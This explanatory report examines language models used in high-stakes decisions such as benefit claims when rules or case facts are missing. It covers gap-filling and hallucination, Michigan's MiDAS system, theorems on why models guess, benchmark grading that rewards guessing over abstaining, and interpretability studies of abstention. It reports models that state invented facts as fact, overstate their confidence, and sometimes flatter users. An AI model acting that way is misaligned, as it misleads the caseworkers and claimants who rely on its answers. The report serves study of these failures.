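# Using language models in high-stakes decisions when training data is incomplete

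## What a consequential decision asks of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, after which it can draft letters, answer questions about law or medicine, and read a long file in seconds. These abilities are useful to organisations that make decisions about people. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning When Not to Decide* that Colorado has piloted AI tools for the staff who rule on unemployment claims, and that New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects fuller information when a claim opens.

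A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's health, liberty, money, work or legal rights. Whoever makes the decision needs the right rule and the right facts about the person, and must notice when either is missing. Language models do not reliably notice such gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, concludes that current techniques reduce fabrication and other failures, but not enough for many high-stakes settings.

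### How a model learns, and why it has no list of what it lacks

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the program predicts the next word of a passage across billions or trillions of examples. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the program's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. The weights come to encode grammar, style and many facts. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the program with selected examples and feedback. People judge its answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. For mathematics and computer code, an automatic check can replace the human judge.

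Nobody enters facts into a language model one at a time. Models learn their own strategies from the data, and these are "inscrutable to us", as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts it. A fact repeated in thousands of documents strongly affects the model's weights, while a fact mentioned in only one may have almost no effect. The model generates a next word in both cases, and users have no list showing which facts it learned well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such answers to the statistics of training and to tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

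Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, found a signal in models' internal activity of whether a person or thing lay inside what the model had learned. The models still mostly produced specific details, even when the researchers offered a vaguer alternative that was correct. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case study in which the mechanism that recognises a familiar name appeared to work separately from the one that retrieves facts about it. Measuring such signals requires access to the model's internals, which a benefits office lacks because it sees only the text.

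Language models don't seem to learn to say "I don't know" from next-word prediction alone. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found that models did not learn to express uncertainty reliably without explicit training, though the experiments used models far smaller than today's. Outsiders can test models for missing knowledge. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested several models on a bank of rare facts and found that each lacked between 67 and 93 percent of them, depending on the language. Models from different families largely lacked the same facts, and bigger models within a family did little better. An office worried that its model doesn't know an obscure rule therefore can't count on a second vendor's model to know it.

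### Two kinds of gap

An invented example shows what can be missing. Marta Lind, a part-time hospital cook, applies to her district council for a hardship payment. The council pays it to anyone whose income averaged less than $1,400 a month over the three months before the claim. Her file holds hospital pay slips for August ($1,310) and September ($1,350), and a receipt for $420 she earned picking apples in August. The October slip is missing. The council also has a local rule that excludes earnings from seasonal farm work, but little has been written about it outside the council's minutes.

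The local rule is a knowledge gap, which is a fact about the world that was missing from the model's training data or appeared there too rarely for the model to learn. The October pay is a case gap, which is a fact about the person or case that is needed for the decision but missing from the file.

Suppose the council asks a model to work out the claim, and the model fills both gaps with reasonable guesses. For October it uses the average of the other two hospital slips, $1,330. For the rule it uses the common one, under which all earnings count. Ms Lind's average comes to $1,470 and the council refuses her. Under the correct local rule, with the same guess for October, her average is $1,330 and she qualifies. But if she worked overtime in October and the hospital paid her $1,700, the correct average is $1,453 and the refusal was right, but for reasons missing from the model's answer.

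The two gaps need different remedies. Giving the model the text of the local rule closes the knowledge gap for every claimant. General training data will not contain Ms Lind's October pay, so a larger or newer model has the same case gap as an old one, and somebody has to ask her or the hospital. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) separates questions on which reliable human knowledge is lacking from questions where credible knowledge exists but the model cannot reach it. Both of Ms Lind's gaps are of the second kind. The council has the written rule and the hospital has its payroll records, so a guess is hard to excuse.

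### Filling, declining and deferring

The model's treatment of October is an example of gap-filling, which means supplying plausible content for a missing fact without marking it as missing. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Gap-filling often produces hallucinations, but not always. If the hospital did pay her $1,330 in October, the model didn't hallucinate her pay, but the council still acted on a figure for which it had no evidence. A model can also hallucinate when the prompt contains the information it needs. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials.

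Abstention means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Deferral means passing the case to a person, or holding it until more facts come in. An abstention would leave Ms Lind's claim where it was, while a deferral ought to produce a letter asking for the October slip. Afane and colleagues argue that holding back is a procedural requirement in legal adjudication, because the proper response to insufficient evidence is more fact-finding. In their test using Colorado's unemployment rules, four leading AI platforms mostly failed to hold back.

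Calibration is agreement between a model's stated or implied confidence and its actual rate of being right. If a model attaches confidence *p* to a batch of answers, calibration requires that

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*,

so that of all the answers it gives at 80 percent, 80 percent are correct. Models tend to fall short in one direction: they systematically overestimate their chance of being correct, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

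Better calibration would help, but it would not settle Ms Lind's claim. If 80 percent of claimants with two slips like hers turn out to qualify, a perfectly calibrated model would report 80 percent, but the council would still not know what she earned in October. Afane and colleagues therefore start with a question that comes before calibration. An adjudicator has to decide whether the available information is enough to answer at all before considering how sure to be of the answer.

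### The jobs a model can do

How much harm a filled gap does depends on the job the office gives the model. The model could extract facts, copying pay figures from the slips into a form, or summarise the file for a caseworker. It could advise by explaining the rules to the caseworker or to Ms Lind. It could recommend a result for a person to approve or reject. Or it could decide, and the payment or refusal would go out without anyone's approval.

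When a language model decides a case using a fact it invented, that fact directly determines the outcome. The same happens when the model only recommends a decision, whenever the approver signs without opening the file. A recommendation such as "average income $1,470, refuse" gives the approver little reason to open it.

Extraction, summary and advice are usually safer, since a person still has to reach the result, but the risk depends more on how the output is used than on what the task is called. If an invented October figure passes from the form straight into a payment program that compares the average with $1,400, the extraction has in effect decided the claim. A summary that doesn't mention the missing slip leaves the caseworker no reason to ask for it. If a model wrongly tells Ms Lind that her farm earnings count, she may never apply, and there will be no file for anyone to review.

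### Older programs that stopped, and one that did not

Programs that apply law to facts are decades older than language models, and some handled missing facts rather well. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of the 1981 Act into if-then rules. To establish whether a man called Peter was a citizen, the program worked backwards from that conclusion to its conditions. When neither the rules nor the stored data could settle a condition, it asked the user for the missing fact, such as whether Peter was born in the U.K. or who his father was. The user could ask why the question arose and see the rule behind it. Where the Act was vague, the program could give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character".

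Afane and colleagues write that early legal expert systems generally deferred when a required fact was unavailable. These systems never scaled, because experts had to translate each statute by hand, provision by provision, and the programs worked poorly when the law changed or a case was unusual.

A program that follows written rules won't necessarily stop when a fact is missing, though. Sergot and colleagues also used a common logic programming convention that treats anything not known as false. This is sensible for exceptions, which can be assumed not to apply unless something shows that they do. It failed for newborns found abandoned in the U.K. whose parents were both unknown. A straightforward use of the convention implied that neither parent qualified, so the infant did not become a citizen under that section. But Parliament had provided that such a child is presumed born to a qualifying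 parent unless someone shows otherwise, so the researchers had to rework the rule. A program can properly fill a gap with an assumption the law supplies, but an assumption chosen by its designers lacks that authority.

Michigan's unemployment agency let a program fill gaps in wage records with an assumption that counted against claimants. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live on 1 October 2013, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, and the agency switched off its automatic fraud rulings in August 2015. MiDAS, a conventional program with decision trees rather than a language model, compared benefit records with the wages employers reported for each quarter. If an employer did not break those wages down by week, as the agency asked, MiDAS divided the quarter's total by 13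 and assigned an equal share to every week. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and then drew benefits would appear to have earned $500 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks on benefits.

One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each week from early April to late June 2014. The agency charged her $4,706 for overpaid benefits and $18,824 as a penalty. (Cole later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during her bankruptcy, so her case illustrates the method better than it proves an injustice.)

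MiDAS also filled in a second piece of missing information, the claimant's intention. Fraud requires an intentional misrepresentation, which the program could not establish. It sent a questionnaire, often to an online account or an old address, and treated silence after 10 or 14 days as proof of intent. Examiners later reviewed the cases and overturned every fraud finding based on a failure to respond. The U.S. Department of Labor had already found, in November 2015, that the agency's practices broke federal law, partly because it judged intent without staff assessing it and sometimes based overpayments on estimated wages. The court said that the wage formula, which spread earnings evenly, may be acceptable for investigating an overpayment, but that a fraud ruling based on it alone "is neither fair nor impartial".

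Afane and colleagues, like many others, give the number of people falsely accused as over 20,000, and they date the accusations to 2015. The court record puts them between October 2013 and August 2015. The number matches an early count: in January 2017 the Associated Press (2017) reported at least 20,000 people wrongly accused and an error rate of 93 percent in the automatic rulings. The full review ended that August, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

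| How the agency had reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes roughly 44,000 reversed findings. The agency did not publish how many people were affected, and one person could have several cases, but the number was probably at least 20,000. The agency added that in most of the reversed cases, residents had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. The gap between 85 and 44 percent can't safely be attributed to adding an investigator, since the cases that went to investigators may have been different to begin with.

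*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures on why the agency reversed its decisions. By May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of these reversals, the agency had averaged wages over the quarter. In another 15 percent it obtained new information by contacting the claimant, and in 7.5 percent the information arrived after the decision. Together, about 19 in 20 reversals involved a fact that the agency did not have when it ruled.

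Correcting the errors took years. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014, and the agency took his tax refund the following June. It later declared its own rulings "null and void" and returned the money. A majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that claimants like Bauserman could seek damages from the state. That October, the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement of a class action over the system.

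Because Michigan's formula was written down, federal reviewers could find the division by 13, object to it, and have the agency look for the cases it had affected. Nobody writes such a rule for a language model. If a model supplies Ms Lind's October pay, it might give $1,330 on one run and a different figure on the next, much as the answers for Kalai's birthday changed from July to June to January.

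## Why models fill gaps in their training data with plausible content

A model whose answer to the same question changes from run to run is picking from a range of answers that it rates as plausible. It could reply that it doesn't know, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain mathematically why it so often doesn't. Their article appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and develops the argument of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They blame both stages of development. Pre-training leads to errors about rarely mentioned facts, even if the training text contains no falsehoods at all. Later training could correct this, but developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. (Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI.)

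### Writing valid text and recognising it

A program that wrote only true statements, with the right frequencies, could also be used to recognise them, because it would give true statements a high probability and false ones a low probability. So if the training data offer no way to tell true statements from false ones, a model trained on those data will produce some false ones.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide a set of plausible texts into the valid texts, V, and the errors, E. For one person's birthday, V contains the correct date and E contains the 364 wrong ones. They then define a classification problem, "Is it valid?". Half of its examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The model classifies a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the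 number of errors, and as an error otherwise.

The share of examples that this classifier labels wrongly is err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The model's own error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E. The theorem is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. Texts to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E| make up some share of its output and some share of the training text, and δ is the difference between those shares.

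The factor of 2 arises because valid texts and errors each make up half the test. The classifier labels an error as valid when the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. It labels a valid text as an error when the model gives that text a probability of 1/|E| or less. Since valid texts make up half the test, doubling the rate of this second mistake gives the share of the training text at or below the threshold. The share of the model's own output at or below the threshold is the same, give or take δ. Valid texts in this range make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one in the range has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output in this range consists of errors.

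Suppose a model must state the birthday of someone it has never read about, and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the correct date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date exceeds the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73 percent.

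### Why pre-training keeps δ small

The theorem would be of little use if δ were large. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps δ small because it minimises the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the training distribution, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x.

If the texts above the threshold make up 40 percent of the training distribution but only 30 percent of the model's output, δ is 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of all those texts by a factor *s* slightly above 1, then rescaling everything so that the total is still 1, lowers the loss. The slope of the loss at *s* = 1 has a size of exactly δ. A model with a sizeable δ can therefore still be improved easily, and training searches for such improvements. The argument assumes only that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. Measurements of OpenAI's GPT-4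 that Kalai and colleagues reprint in the first version fit this argument. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, and reinforcement learning then made it less so.

A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, and the theorem allows for this. In the birthday example, the training text always gives a date and this model never does, so δ is 1 and the lower bound on the error rate falls below zero. But pre-training adjusts the model to reduce this kind of mismatch.

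Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. The model can learn how often writers answer a certain kind of question with "I don't know", but what those writers didn't know has little to do with what is missing from the model's training data.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues point out in OpenAI's summary of their work that large pre-trained models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unclosed. A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur throughout the training text, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern.

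The arbitrary-facts theorem covers this case. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. "I don't know" also counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99 percent, any learning method produces a model for which

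err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The singleton rate comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating "missing mass", the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and 15 are the only ones of their species, a butterfly picked at random from the catch has a 15 percent chance of belonging to a species absent from the other 99. The next butterfly caught will be compared with 100 others instead of 99, which makes little difference, so 15 percent is a good estimate of the chance that it belongs to a new species. Similarly, the share of birthday statements about people who appear only once estimates the chance that the next question is about someone who doesn't appear at all.

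The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then treats the unseen birthdays as if they were drawn after training, since the training data contain no information about them. Whatever labels the classifier has given by then, it will on average get half of the "Is it valid?" test wrong for the people with those birthdays. Doubling that half gives the whole missing mass, which is roughly sr.

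The theorem allows for a model that correctly recalls every fact it saw only once in training. The supplement describes a learner that memorises every answer it has seen, including these singletons, and guesses uniformly on unseen questions whenever it doesn't abstain. Its δ is zero, and its error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where |E| here is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. All of its errors are about facts that the training data never contained, and the singletons only show how many such facts there are likely to be.

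Kalai and colleagues give the rule of thumb that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a model is expected to make errors on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. The small terms in their bound, which are the same in the first version and in *Nature*, show when this holds. Suppose the data contain a billion birthday statements and 20 percent of them concern people who appear nowhere else. The two terms subtracted from the 20 percent are then 2/364, or 0.0055, and the sampling term, (35 + 6 × 20.72)/31,623, or 0.0050. With δ at zero, the error rate is at least 18.9 percent, and the memorising learner's is at most 20.0 percent. With a million statements, the sampling term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7 percent. With 10,000 statements, the sampling term is about 0.90 and the theorem guarantees no minimum. The rule is therefore sound for very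 large collections of facts, such as those used in pre-training. Kalai and colleagues also report that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

The rate also applies only if people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. An office that asks mainly about obscure facts should expect a higher rate.

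Kalai and colleagues mention facts from town meeting notes among the likely singletons, and the farm-work rule in Ms Lind's case is very similar. However, a local rule isn't quite an arbitrary fact. Most councils count all earnings, so a model that guesses the common rule will usually be right, but it will be wrong wherever the local rule differs.

Models also hallucinate about things that aren't rare in their training data. Authors and publishers repeat the titles of books and articles in many places, so few titles should appear only once in the data, yet invented references have been a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. More generally, a model may be badly suited to a task. Their example is the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Suppose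 such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". It predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it can't distinguish the two sentences and will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK are a modern example. Models process text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes it harder for them to count letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

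### Why later training leaves guessing in place

Unlike pretraining, post-training doesn't have to imitate the training text, so it can teach a model to abstain. Many techniques reduce hallucination, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the way developers score models hinders these techniques.

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability *q* of being right, a guess earns *q* points on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever *q* is above zero. For example, guessing a random date for a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

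Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Several of the ten use a language model for grading, and such models sometimes accept long wrong answers.

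The effect shows up in a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-5-mini answered fewer questions correctly than o4-mini because it left more of them unanswered, but o4-mini gave wrong answers almost four times as often. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, with 21.8 percent correct against 20.2 percent for o4-mini.

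Developers use such scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so they can unintentionally produce models that tend to guess. Kalai and colleagues base this part of their argument on incentives. They did not trace the effect through an actual training run, and their article does not show how much of today's guessing it explains.

The remedy they propose is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error. An answer with probability *q* of being right then earns

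*q* − (1 − *q*)L

on average. This is above zero when *q*(1 + L) > L, that is, when *q* exceeds the threshold t = L/(1 + L). Rewarding each abstention with t points, and giving errors 0, creates the same incentive. (The first version misprints the penalty for a threshold of 75 percent as 2; it is 3.)

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
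|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.00 |

The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. A single model can then do well at every penalty setting by adjusting how confident it must be to answer. When the scoring is hidden, the model has no basis for choosing between a 50 and a 90 percent confidence threshold, and the developer has to choose between a model that guesses more and one that abstains more. An office could likewise set its own threshold based on the consequences of a wrong decision.

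### What four models did when told the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (The notes to their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2.) They asked each model every SimpleQA question, with and without a safeguard. The safeguard has the model answer twice and judge whether its answers agree. If they don't, the reply becomes "I don't know". For hidden scoring, the researchers collected one set of answers and rescored it at each penalty. For stated scoring, they added the scoring rule to every question and asked again.

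| Model | Safeguard | Hidden, L = 0 | Hidden, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | no | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | no | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
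| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

With hidden scoring and no penalty for errors (L = 0), which is ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowered every model's score, but it also prevented many errors. Each error loses one more point at L = 1 than at L = 0, so subtracting the L = 1 score from the L = 0 score gives the error rate. GPT-5's error rate fell from 44 to 14 percent, while its correct answers fell from 49 to 42 percent. A developer who measures only accuracy would therefore reject a safeguard that a benefits office would be glad to have.

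When the scoring was stated, the safeguard helped every model at every penalty, including zero. The results at L = 1 are a fairer test than those at zero, where abstaining has no benefit and the researchers switched to a safeguard that picks the better of two answers.

Stating the penalty also helped without any safeguard at L = 1, where it raised all four models' scores, Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at L = 3 and L = 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero even when told the rule, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to everything. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers a model chose to give were right, when its instructions required 75 percent to break even. Scores were also negative under hidden scoring. The figures in the table imply a range from about −0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.9 for Grok 4 at L = 3, and from −1.8 to −3.7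 at L = 9.

These results come from 2025 models answering trivia questions with default settings, and the numbers won't apply to newer models or to benefit claims. The useful finding for consequential decisions is that telling a model how much errors matter changed its behaviour in the right direction, but by too little when errors mattered most.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues deny that language models will always hallucinate, though readers often take their theorems to mean this. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), for example, cites them for the view that hallucination is an inevitable consequence of next-token prediction. In the first version of their paper, they limit inevitability to base models, meaning models that have had only pre-training. Their counterexample is a program that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers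 and a calculator to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The theorem implies that a model that avoids errors must have a large δ, which measures the difference between what the model generates and what its training text contains. Such a model can still be calibrated in the sense of reporting its confidence accurately, even if it has a large δ because it refuses to guess birthdays.

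A deployed model can also close some gaps in its knowledge by searching for documents. Kalai and colleagues caution that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

Others argue for firmer limits. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes that models free of hallucination "are mathematically impossible". Its main proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. List all possible models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Define the true answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s reply, the true answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s reply, and continue down the list. Every model is then wrong at least once. (A second theorem extends this to infinitely many errors per model. The printed proof matches question k with model k mod (k + 1), which is always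 k, so it again catches each model only once. A list that keeps returning to every model would repair it.)

A further proof concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing showed that no algorithm can answer this for all programs, so a model that must always answer yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many of them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also shows that the number of examples needed to learn unrelated facts grows at least in proportion to the number of facts.

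Neither of the two impossibility proofs treats abstaining as a way to avoid hallucination. The diagonal argument counts "I don't know" as a hallucination because it differs from the true answer, and the halting argument doesn't allow the model to give that response. But an abstention isn't a false statement, so neither proof shows that the database with a calculator must make false statements. The proofs do establish that no model can answer every question correctly. The diagonal argument also constructs its "truth" specifically so that each listed model gets something wrong, and there is no reason to think that the rules for a hardship payment are like that.

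Abstention has drawbacks. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or miss some valid ones. A general chatbot that kept declining to answer might lose its users, but a council can accept such a chatbot if somebody then looks up the rule.

The singleton theorem doesn't cover Ms Lind's October pay, which is a case gap, because Kalai and colleagues exclude errors that depend on context missing from the prompt. Their point about grading still applies, because right-or-wrong tests give no credit for asking for more information.

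### How a model comes to answer or abstain

Research on models' internals has begun to show how models guess. Srinivas and colleagues found a signal of unfamiliarity that models mostly didn't act on. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten open models of 3 to 14 billion weights on questions with no known answer and on reading tasks whose text didn't contain the answer.

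Before a model produces its first word, it scores every possible word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score of any word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any word that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". They predicted that the model would answer if this margin was positive and abstain if it was negative, which matched the model's full reply in 97.6 percent of cases. When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, the margin was higher for the answerable question 81 percent of the time. However, the margin was still positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, and the models answered most of those.

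A median of 5.2 percent of the components accounted for most of the effect on the margin. A model processes information in successive layers. Components that favour answering tended to act in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the accumulated push towards answering. Strengthening the answering components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but strengthening the abstaining components a thousandfold still did not prevent answers to many unanswerable questions.

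A small program that reads these components decided correctly whether to answer 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the model's own margin. It also cut unnecessary abstentions from 32 to 13 percent. The same kind of program reached only 69 percent when it read an equal number of randomly chosen components, which is good evidence that the researchers had found the right ones. The study covers failures to abstain, but not wrong answers to answerable questions. The largest models tested had 35 billion weights, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems have.

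*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) altered the internal activity of language models and measured how their abstentions changed. About 67 percent of the effect came through changes in the model's confidence in the possible answers, and 26 percent through changes in how readily the model answered at a given level of confidence. Confidence therefore drives abstention, and a model may guess because it is too confident or because it answers at too low a level of confidence. The negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9 could come from either. The confidence that models stated in words was a poorer guide to whether they were right, but it still helped to predict when they would abstain.

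Other work supports the idea that the problem starts in pre-training. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified individual units whose activity predicts hallucination and traced them to the base models. Increasing their activity made models more likely to accept false premises and flatter the user, which suggests a general tendency to go along with whatever the user asks. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* objects that *H-Neurons* never directly measured whether the same units appear across different sets of questions, a standard check for such claims. None of these studies tests the effect of grading.

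The two kinds of gap may share some of this machinery. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of questions that differ in one detail. To imitate missing knowledge, they took a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and replaced the title with that of an invented novel. To imitate an incomplete request, they removed the year from a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale*, a title that more than one film has used. For each kind of question, they computed the average difference in a small model's internal activity between the paired versions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model was answering. Adding it increased abstentions and subtracting it reduced them. The difference computed from one kind of question also changed abstention on the other, so the two differences overlap. But adding it also made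 the model decline more questions it could have answered.

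## How often current models guess, and which facts they lack

Developers have replaced the models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026, and the newer ones know considerably more. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of expert knowledge from a company that compares AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 percent of the questions correctly. On the first version, in November 2025, no model answered more than 39 percent correctly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October, it removed those that had become too easy, and models' net scores fell by 2 points on average, so easier questions don't explain the improvement. A model that knows more can still guess when it doesn't know an answer, so the benchmark measures knowledge and guessing separately.

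### Accuracy and restraint

In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an automated program writes questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and discards any that are ambiguous or too easy. Every question has a short, exact answer. For one question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. The models have no search tool or documents, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model, called a judge model, then grades the replies. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis asks each model every question once.

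Out of every 100 questions, let *c* be the number that a model answers correctly, *p* partially correctly and *i* incorrectly, and let *a* be the number on which it abstains. Then

accuracy = *c*%, net score = *c* − *i*, hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model on the list, answers 79 of 100 questions correctly. Its net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it gives 12 wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it fails to answer correctly, or 57 percent. (Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 percent.) Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4 percent.

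The 4 percent figure means that of every 100 questions Gemini 4 Carbon did not get right, it answered about 4 wrongly and either abstained or gave a partially correct answer on the other 96. A caseworker with an answer on the screen needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong, and could easily mistake the 4 percent for that share. The last column of this table gives it, leaving out partially correct answers. The first three rows use the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues.

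| Model | Correct, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 49% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than half of Fable 5.2's hallucination rate, yet its answers were wrong more than four times as often because it lacked so many of the facts. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4 percent, but how often its answers are wrong also depends on its accuracy. If it answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, 2 of its 52 answers would be wrong, or about 4 percent. If it answered only 10 correctly, 26 percent of its answers would be wrong. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8 percent, but it is small enough that it probably contains few expert facts.

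The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 learned the correct answers to the 9 questions per 100 on which it now abstains or gives a nearly correct answer, it would make no new errors. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57 to 100 percent, because all 12 of its remaining failures would be wrong answers. It would also lose more than a point on Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability, which gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5 percent.

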